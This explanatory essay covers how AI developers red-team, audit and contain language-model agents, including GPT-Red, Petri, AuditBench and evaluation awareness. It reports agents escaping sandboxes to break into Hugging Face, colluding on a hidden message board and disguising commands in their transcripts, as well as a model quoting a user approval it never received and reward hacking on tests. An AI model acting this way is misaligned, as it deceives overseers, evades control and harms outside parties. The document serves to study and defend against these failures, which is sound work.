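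The researchers caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider. The comparison couldn't test this because the competition supplied the scenarios. It measured how well each side exploited a given opening, but finding unknown violations also requires noticing that an opening exists.

GPT-Red has worked outside its training tasks. In OpenAI's office, an AI agent ran a vending machine, taking requests from staff and setting prices. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

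OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a new exercise based on the competition scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. The attacks that people had originally written for the competition all failed, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success.

GPT-5.6 did less well on harder material that OpenAI had also held back, including the strongest half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks, sets of tasks not used in training, and the whole field of agentic coding. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. Ambiguous tasks and grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests, but many of the remaining failures are presumably real. Even 89% is much too low to rely on without other safeguards when a coding agent must never delete a user's photographs.

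The 4% figure also needs care because the exercise tested GPT-5.6 in new scenarios but against GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on. In the KataGo experiments, a program that could beat every adversary from its own training still lost to a newly trained one. The human attacks give an independent check, but people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and did not adapt them to it. A stricter test would train a new attacker, from a different starting model, against the finished GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content, so its failure to find successful attacks in those areas is weaker evidence of safety.

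### When the defender is more capable than the attacker

A low success rate can mean that the defender is robust or that the attacker is weak. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, 2025) studied how much the attacker's ability matters, using more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals would not distort the results, and tried several attack methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

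More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a is the attacker's exam score and t is the target's, the typical relationship was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula gives these predictions:

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
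|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 60% | 80% | 8% |
| 60% | 90% | 2% |

If a developer kept the same attacker while releasing more and more capable models, the attacker's success rate would fall towards zero, even if the models had as many weaknesses as before. The researchers expect human testers to become less effective too as models overtake them. Self-play partly avoids this problem, because an attacker that starts as a copy of the defender begins with the same general ability.

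Four early Llama models were exceptions, much harder to attack than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. The curve may also underestimate models trained specifically to attack, since an exam score doesn't measure that skill. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and became a much better attacker, though the two might get similar scores on a general exam. Exam scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted an attacker's success better than scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be an important part of attacking. That would make sense for attacks that talk a model out of a refusal, but finding a hole in a sandbox probably calls for different skills.

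### How far the resistance extends

The experiments give good reason to expect that a defender trained this way will resist the attacks used in training and many similar ones. The coding agent, for example, could make far fewer deletions when a file contains malicious instructions. The experiments are much weaker evidence about ordinary work. Nobody attacked the agent that deleted Guillemot's home directory, and an attacker that specialises in planted instructions would probably not have tried a faulty clean-up step. The developer can also reward the attacker for innocent requests that lead to a violation, but the defender will still train only on the requests the attacker finds.

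The judge also limits the search because the attacker learns to avoid attacks that the judge misses. Suppose the program compares only the files inside the project. An attack that makes the agent delete photographs elsewhere earns no reward, however often it works, so training steers the attacker away from it. The agent loses no points for the deletion, so training doesn't teach it to stop. Longer training makes this worse, because the attacker becomes less and less likely to produce the attacks that would expose the problem. The developer can catch some of these cases by saving the attacker's early, unrewarded attempts and checking a sample of them with a full comparison of the disk.

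## Auditing agents that investigate a model's behaviour

An *auditing agent* is usually an ordinary language model with no special training in attack, unlike an attacker trained through self-play, which keeps looking for whatever its judge rewards. A person describes a situation in plain words, and the agent explores it by questioning the target over many turns and following up anything odd. It leaves a record for another model or a person to judge. Developers use such agents mainly to look for violations of rules that no program can check, such as "never mislead the user", and for faults that nobody has defined in advance.

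### How Petri runs an audit

Petri starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario. For the coding agent, a developer might write, "See whether the target deletes files outside its project when the disk is full and the user is in a hurry." The auditor plans an approach, writes the target's standing instructions, sends messages as the user, and invents tools for the target to call. When the target lists a folder or runs a command, the auditor makes up the result. There is no real disk, so the target can issue a destructive command without harming anyone.

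The auditor can also rewind the conversation. Suppose the target refuses to touch a folder of photographs because the user mentioned a wedding. The auditor can go back to before that message, describe the folder as "old backups" instead, and continue. It can also *prefill* the target's reply by writing its opening words and letting the target continue. When the auditor stops, a judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as deception, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive praise or agreement). People can then read the transcripts with the worst scores.

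A transcript of a target model misbehaving in a simulated environment is weaker evidence than a record of actual damage, such as a list of missing photographs. It shows that the target issued a harmful command, but in an environment the auditor made up. If the invented folder listing contradicted itself, or the auditor wrote half of the dangerous reply, the target might behave differently on a real machine. Readers can see in the transcript what the auditor contributed, and the developer can check whether the behaviour recurs by rebuilding the scenario on a disposable machine.

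For Petri's first release in October 2025, Anthropic ran it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, narrowly ahead of GPT-5, but its responses often included speculation about whether it was in a test, which complicated the comparison. Anthropic described the results as very provisional. The scenarios leave many situations untested, and the auditor can find only what a current model is able to find.

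Some of the individual findings were more informative than the scores. In one group of scenarios, the target model did a routine task for a fictional company, such as summarising documents, and found evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Several models tried to expose the company without being asked. When the researchers changed one element of the story at a time, they found that models were less likely to blow the whistle if their instructions gave them less freedom to act, if the company's leaders were not involved, or if the wrongdoing was less serious. But some models also tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been responding to a familiar kind of story more than to any harm. A fixed set of test questions would have measured how often models blew the whistle without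 revealing this possible explanation.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. The new ones include collusion between agents and a target that can call on a second model with no safety training. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every scenario, and three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript. This gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each target. Using models from different companies made it less likely that the audit would miss a fault that one company's models all overlook.

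The choice of scenarios can still skew the results. Anthropic suggests trying draft scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to see whether the scenarios can provoke any misbehaviour. This saves effort, but a developer who keeps only the scenarios that work on older models may discard some that would have revealed misbehaviour in a newer one.

### Anthropic's audit of its own models

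A *system card* is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. It describes a much larger audit of the same general kind, with about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. One session can contain dozens of conversations because the investigator can rewind and start again.

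In many sessions the investigator gave the target real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code. Real tools are a considerable improvement for testing a constraint like the deletion rule, because a real file system handles junctions correctly even if the investigator is unfamiliar with them. Some scenarios started from real sessions in which a model had done something destructive or reckless, to explore how those sessions might have continued.

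A judge model scored every transcript on several dozen qualities, including ones that barely applied, such as political propaganda in a conversation about personal finance. The average scores therefore depend on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare models.

In the audit of Mythos 5.1, the two investigators were its predecessor, Mythos 5, and a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5 trained without safeguards. Mythos 5 was also the judge. Both models are closely related to Mythos 5.1 and share much of its background. Related models may agree that a transcript looks fine because they share an assumption, and the audit had no judge from another company that might have disagreed.

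The predecessor may also be unable to spot what its successor can do. Anthropic ran into this problem elsewhere in the same project. Before training Mythos 5.1, it used older models to check the training tasks for loopholes that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. The older models were not capable enough to find some of them, and training then rewarded Mythos 5.1 for exploiting those loopholes. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more loopholes when they get much more computing time and better instructions, which can make up for some of the difference in ability.

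Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, and better than Mythos 5. It ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models. But it was more likely than Opus 5 to believe claims of authority that it could not verify, and to go ahead without required human approval.

Anthropic also found that last fault in real work when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 passed it by quoting an approval of the deletions that the user had never written. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the work that Anthropic monitored. The audit and the monitoring both found this fault, which is some evidence that the audit's scenarios resemble real use, at least for this kind of fault.

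The audit missed other things. An outside partner discovered that Fable 5.1 had used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox, in one of thousands of trials. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents, and that its internal evaluations did not. It lists several likely blind spots:

- Simulated scenarios may unfold differently from real ones, and flaws in a sandbox can give the test away.
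- The audit has limited coverage of very long trajectories, and the investigator plays any other agents itself, which may not be realistic.
- Most sessions are in English.
- The audit mostly uses *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting round safety training, to study misuse by people, and does not look for subtler changes in the model's behaviour afterwards.
- It has too few tasks that are impossible to complete without breaking out of the sandbox.

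A coding agent that works overnight alongside other agents would fall into several of these gaps at once.

Even in the situations it covers, the audit has too few sessions to rule out rare violations. By the rule of three, 4,100 independent sessions without a violation would still be consistent with a violation rate as high as about one session in 1,400. Sessions that share a scenario are not fully independent, so the real bound is looser.

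A developer cannot use an audit that finds violations to estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. Anthropic explains in another account of its auditing work that the search deliberately looks for interesting failures and often ends up with scenarios tailored to the models it was working on. A second model may do better on those scenarios only because they were not tailored to it.

The same caution applies to *Gram* (2026), an auditing framework from Google DeepMind. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of its simulated runs. But Gram uses 17 scenarios that give the model an incentive to commit sabotage, so we shouldn't expect sabotage at that rate in ordinary tasks. Many of the cases came from overeagerness, with the models pursuing a goal too hard or playing a role too enthusiastically.

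### How often the agents find a planted behaviour

Researchers tested auditing methods with human teams before they used agents. In a 2025 exercise, four teams investigated a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective, and three of them found it. Such an exercise is hard to repeat with the same people, because they already know the answer. Later that year Anthropic replaced the teams with AI agents. According to *Automated AI Alignment Auditing*, a summary of the work, an agent that carried out an open-ended investigation succeeded 42% of the time, while one that built tests for a behaviour named in advance succeeded 88% of the time. Knowing what to look for evidently makes the job much easier, but a developer looking for unknown faults doesn't have that advantage.

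Those results came from very few targets. *AuditBench*, released in February 2026, provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations, deferring to users who are wrong, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing a model that behaves that way. All four were then trained not to admit the behaviour when questioned, using either a milder or a stricter method.

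The researchers gave the investigation to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and, in most of the experiments, use one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each target and tool. These are some of the results:

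| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Reading a set of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Prefilling the target's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue a piece of plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

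In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results. When the investigator used the same three techniques by itself, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat alone. The techniques could bring out the evidence, but the investigator did not use them well.

*AuditBench* calls this a *tool-to-agent gap* and offers three explanations, one of which is that agents neglect good tools. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for making the target continue plain text, it never used the tool. When it could prefill the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

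A tool can also distract the agent. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and in half of these runs they used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found the model's habit of deferring to users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but its strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 of 64, down from 60). The attempt to make targets more honest caused a similar distraction, because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued those instead.

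An agent can also have the evidence and fail to see what it means. One model's hidden behaviour was to become more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigators misread it as sycophancy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. A tool that reads internal activity picked up signs of competitive programming, but the investigators followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code.

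As in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. The best tool reached 86.6% on the first group, but no tool raised the success rate on the second by more than 2.1 percentage points.

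These figures give some idea of how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If that chance is 50% before the audit, it falls to 39% when a search with a recall of 35.5% finds nothing. It falls to 30% if the recall is 58%, and to 44% if the recall is 22.2%. Several features of the benchmark make the investigator look better than it is. It knew there was a planted behaviour to find, it had ten guesses, and wrong guesses did not lower its success rate. But Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest investigator available even then, and *AuditBench* suggests that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

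The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. One group of models criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these models, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 15 of 16 when a helper model supplied the prompts.

### When the target recognises the test

The *AuditBench* models hid their behaviour because researchers had trained them to. A target can also look better than it is because it recognises the audit and behaves more carefully. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*.

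The simplest way to measure whether the target model recognises a test is to have a judge model read each transcript, including the target's written reasoning, and flag any mention of being tested. This misses cases where the target recognises the test without mentioning it. For those, Anthropic uses a *natural language autoencoder*, which converts a model's internal activity at a given word into a plain English description. An investigator then compares these descriptions with what the model wrote.

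In one scenario from the Mythos 5.1 audit, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many months. An early version of Mythos 5.1 handled this well, declining to make the user's major decisions and pointing them towards friends and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned a test, but one description of its internal activity was "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". A model generated these descriptions, so they could be mistaken, but several from different points in the conversation had the same theme.

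Anthropic now scores audit transcripts for evaluation awareness on a scale of 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the model's recognition that it is being tested to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the figures for successive models. Claude Opus 5 scored 6 or more on 32% of transcripts, Mythos 5.1 on 35%, Opus 5.5 on 36% and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on 43%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this recognition changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

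The size of the correction depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose the coding agent breaks the deletion rule in 1% of runs when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of tests of every kind, the audit will measure 0.6%, which is a small error. But agents often recognise a test because it offers a tempting chance to break a rule. If the agent recognises 99% of the scenarios that offer such a chance, the audit will measure 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate.

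A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large in the newest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and telling a model that it is being tested is much cruder than letting it work that out. Even so, an audit that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test could miss about four fifths of the cheating on a task like this one.

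Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's readings of internal activity include cases where the model treated its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action for that reason. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend, with good reason, counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the scene as a simulation. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its victims were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

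### Making audits more realistic

Petri 2.0 tries to keep the target from recognising that it is being tested. Before each of the auditor's messages reaches the target, a second model, the *realism classifier*, checks whether the message could plausibly occur in real use. If not, the auditor has to rewrite it. The classifier might reject a folder listing that contradicts an earlier one, or a user message saying, unprompted, that nobody is watching.

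Some unrealistic details have to stay. A scenario about misusing unusual authority, for example, must give the target that authority, even if it looks suspicious. The classifier therefore has to remove clumsy details without removing the temptation, and Anthropic admits that the classifier sometimes filters too much or too little. The researchers also rewrote the scenarios by hand. They added specific names and places, removed wording that implied a lack of oversight, and moved the temptations later in the conversation, among more ordinary material.

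On Claude models, the classifier and the rewritten scenarios together cut evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2%, and the rewritten scenarios alone by 21.7%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had recognised 40% of tests would still recognise about 21%.

The figures count only cases where the target said it recognised an evaluation, and the researchers used these same statements to guide their changes. They expect unspoken recognition to have fallen too, but did not have firm evidence of how much. The changes may have removed the cues that models tend to mention and left others in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

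Making the audit more realistic also made it less likely to find drastic actions that models took on their own initiative. Several models took fewer of these actions after the changes, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had missed the temptation, which now came later and stood out less. For the deletion rule, a developer could distinguish better behaviour from a missed temptation by counting only the runs in which the agent opened the folder of photographs.

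### Claude's review of the audit

Several of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 contain a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", in which a Claude model examines the company's account of its alignment tests. Mythos 5 reviewed the account in the Mythos 5.1 card. It received a near-final draft and access to many internal Slack channels, which contained most of the staff's discussion of the assessment. It could also direct other agents. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. To keep earlier reviews from influencing it, Anthropic also told it to avoid reading discussion of them.

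Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate and unusually candid. The figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its criticisms were about what the draft had left out:

- Staff had grouped the sandbox incident that the outside partner reported with two other worrying observations, which the draft covered only in general terms.
- The draft did not mention one borderline audit result about sensitive content.
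- The list of blind spots omitted some that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

Anthropic agreed with the review's broad conclusions and published it with a reply. It could not describe the two observations without other organisations' permission, and considered both less concerning than the sandbox incident. It had left out the borderline result because that result was within the range of random variation. It disagreed that rare behaviours were a gap in the audit, arguing that no practical number of sessions could measure them well. In the card, Anthropic mentions no change to the assessment as a result of the review.

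Such a review can compare the published account with the private record, which outside readers cannot do. This one made three omissions public, so anyone deciding how much to trust the card can take them into account. The reviewer also had time to follow up far more of the internal discussion than a busy employee would.

The review adds much less confidence in the audit itself. Mythos 5 did not retest Mythos 5.1 for the review. It checked the report against the company's discussions, and a fault that everyone had overlooked would appear in neither. Mythos 5 had also been an investigator in the audit and its only judge. If it had misjudged a transcript, the figure in the card would still match the data, because the data would contain the same error.

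Having Mythos 5.1 review its own assessment would be weaker still, since a fault the audit missed could also affect the review. A model from another company would be more independent, but Anthropic would have to show it the same private messages. Outsiders can't replay the review because they can't read the Slack channels.

### Criticism from outside

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for these two earlier models with four previous Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula examined whether an outsider could verify what the cards report, but did not test the models. It found that nobody could independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depended on private testing methods, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't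 offer to the public.

They also objected that the card used a reassuring headline and gave little prominence to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

Both statements can be true, because an average over many scenarios can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose one scenario in a hundred gives the model a chance to sabotage research, and the rate of sabotage there rises from 1% to 7%. The overall rate of misbehaviour then rises by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer who cares about a particular constraint therefore needs the result for that constraint and the number of scenarios that tested it.

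Simula also found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about comparisons with other models and about test questions that had leaked into training data. Anthropic later stated in the opening summary of its card for Mythos 5.1 that the model had slightly regressed from Opus 5, which partly addresses the complaint about emphasis.

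The complaint about verification is harder to address. Anyone can run Petri and its public scenarios, but not Anthropic's internal audit. Publishing all 2,100 internal scenarios would let outsiders check the results, but the scenarios could then end up in the training data of later models, which might learn to recognise them. A developer could instead give an outside auditor private access to the scenarios and the finished model, and let them choose a different judge.

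## When agents test the walls that contain them

Many of the searches described so far use a throwaway machine, where a coding agent can delete files without harming anyone. This works only if the agent can't get out, so the machine's boundary is itself a safety constraint. For example, the boundary might have to keep every agent inside off the internet. A developer can look for violations by telling the kind of agent the boundary has to contain to try to escape.

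### OpenAI's containment exercise

In October 2026, OpenAI published the results of having AI agents test the security of the systems in which it trains and evaluates its most capable models. According to DIGIT's *OpenAI report reveals how AI models escape security controls* (2026), the company asked teams of its strongest agents to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries inside OpenAI's network, and pass information between environments that should have been isolated.

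The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. Each *AuditBench* investigator wrote about 25,000, so even one hundred billion would cover four million investigations. OpenAI also gave some of the agents source code and technical documentation, so they didn't have to work out how the systems were built. A weakness found this way is real, but the exercise doesn't show how long an agent without this material would take to find it.

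The agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave the training systems limited internet access. In several experiments they broke out of a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and ran their own code on the real one. Some of the flaws were in logging and monitoring services, which staff might need in order to notice an escape. Agents on separate virtual machines also exchanged information without a network connection, though OpenAI noted that most of these channels were slow and would be difficult to exploit.

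OpenAI then patched software, tightened its network restrictions and added monitoring. Some of the flaws were in open-source software that other organisations use too, so it worked on fixes with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby/Docker, three projects for isolating programs from one another.

### Checking whether an agent got out

An escape is much easier to check than a breach of a rule like "never mislead the user", because the check only has to establish whether data crossed the boundary. Suppose a developer stores a random 20-digit number on one isolated machine and asks the agents to get it to another. If the number turns up on the second machine, the chance that an agent guessed it correctly is one in 10^20. OpenAI's agents exchanged similar made-up secrets. A server outside the boundary can detect internet access by recording whatever arrives. Neither check depends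 on the agent's honesty or a judge model's assessment, so the search can report escapes with almost no false positives.

The searcher's recall, the share of weaknesses it finds, is harder to establish, but a developer can estimate it by planting weaknesses in a test boundary. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) provides 18 scenarios for this purpose. They use *containers*, which isolate programs on a shared computer and are usually easier to escape than virtual machines. Leading models reliably escaped containers that had been misconfigured in common ways, and they had some success on harder scenarios. If a searcher fails the easy scenarios, its failure to escape from a real training system is very weak evidence that the system is secure.

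### Agents that escaped for a score

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tested a real boundary without anyone asking them to. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report states that they ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

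In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report findings from a visit to OpenAI for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the intended flaw in the software could not be exploited. They had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not read transcripts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the attack did not improve the agents'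 scores. It also reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The planned exercise in October tested boundaries that OpenAI had listed in advance, whereas the agents in July went wherever they thought a passing score might be, including the servers of a company unconnected to the test. The July agents also reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. Such cooperation is a problem for anyone who relies on one agent to check another, and a test of a single agent in a single sandbox would have missed it. OpenAI's third goal in October, passing information between isolated environments, covers at least part of what such a test would miss.

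The incident also shows how the simple check can fail. In May, the agents made their first message board by leaving notes for one another on a server that supplied software packages, using a shared login OpenAI had given them. A rule against exploiting security flaws would have allowed this, so the constraint has to cover any exchange of information between agents that should be working alone.

The records may also be unreliable. The agents did a good deal of research into altering their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised at least one command. The cases they saw were small in scale, but a developer who wants to know whether an agent escaped should keep the evidence somewhere the agent can't write to.

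Other organisations had incidents that summer. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during its own tests of OpenAI models and, according to OpenAI, contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that they did not need to escape because they had been given internet access by mistake.

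### What a quiet period is worth

After a developer repairs the weaknesses found in a search like the one in October, a few months without an agent getting out are not enough to conclude that the boundary is complete. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives several reasons for this caution.

In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the package server. It blocked the flaw they had used, withdrew their credentials and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. The repairs were sensible, but they addressed only the violations OpenAI had found.

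OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training while the company strengthened its research environments and had them attacked as a test. On 20 September, a research model in training was trying to look up information about a person and found that it could contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the October exercise was part of its response.

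A period can also seem quiet because nobody noticed the escapes. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reached the internet on 8 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to them came on 19 July. An internal team had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June another alert led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. For several weeks, the senior staff responsible for security did not know that the boundary had failed.

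One way to estimate how many weaknesses remain is to run two separate searches and see how much their findings overlap. Ecologists count fish in a lake by a similar method. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two searches each find 20 weaknesses, and 10 of them are the same. The estimated total is 40, and the searches have found 30 between them, so about 10 remain. If 16 are the same, the estimate is 25 and about one remains. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Copies of one model are not independent, so their overlap will be large and the estimate too low. A different model, or people, should therefore do the second search.

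Even a good estimate goes out of date, because each new service is a possible way out and each new model may be able to exploit something its predecessor couldn't.

### Searching without causing damage

A planner can look for violations in a simulation without harming anyone, but an agent that tests a real boundary may commit the violation it is looking for. For example, ExploitGym, which was meant to measure whether models could break into software, ended with a break-in at another company.

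The made-up secrets in OpenAI's exercise are one precaution. If an agent moves one across a boundary, the developer learns about the weakness and loses nothing of value. This protects only the data that the developer has replaced, so an agent that breaks into a real logging service on the way to a fake secret can still read the real logs.

Another safeguard is to run the search offline, so that an agent that gets through one barrier still has no route to the outside world. OpenAI had moved in this direction by August, with controls designed so that breaking into any one machine or service would not be enough to reach the internet. This helps only if the barriers fail independently. If each of two barriers fails 1% of the time, both fail in only 0.01% of cases when they are independent, but in 1% when both depend on the same faulty service. The package server was a shared dependency of this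 sort, which agents used both to communicate and to reach the internet.

Cutting off an agent's internet access can also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. In May, OpenAI gave an offline agent a spreadsheet task without realising that the task was impossible without files stored online. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to get out through the package server. Developers who remove internet access therefore have to supply any online resources the tasks require or drop those tasks.

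Live monitoring is meant to catch agents that escape. OpenAI says that the guardrails on its released products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, but the agents in that test ran without them. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

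The September escape tested this approach, with mixed results. Monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes. The August policy gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false or pause the run, so under that policy the run would have stopped after about 45 minutes. DIGIT reports that it continued until about two and a half hours after the first connection. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that an automatic shutdown system should have ended the run but failed.

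In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further safeguards. Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. Research jobs must also stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a large improvement on two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds only start with the order, so if detection still takes 15 minutes, an agent has nearly 16 minutes outside. The developer should therefore rehearse the whole sequence, from escape to halt, with an agent that actually escapes into a simulated internet.

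### Restricting the attacker and what it finds

An agent that is good at escaping from OpenAI's systems would probably be good at breaking into other people's. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept GPT-Red, its trained attacker, inside the company because it worked too well to release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also locked away the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage.

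Restricting access to a model makes that model harder to misuse. It is less clear how long this will delay attackers, because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Escaping from a badly configured container also doesn't require OpenAI's best model.

The findings also need protection, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses is useful to anyone who wants to break in. But keeping the list secret leaves every other user of the same software exposed, so the usual practice is to tell the maintainers privately and give them time to prepare a fix. OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the package server, about the first flaw on 6 July, a day after discovering that agents had taken over the server. This didn't protect OpenAI two days later, when the agents used a different flaw.

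### When training rewards escape

A developer who rewards agents for crossing boundaries may end up with agents that cross them when nobody has asked. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face incident suggests that the company did this by accident. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Training then reinforced such behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

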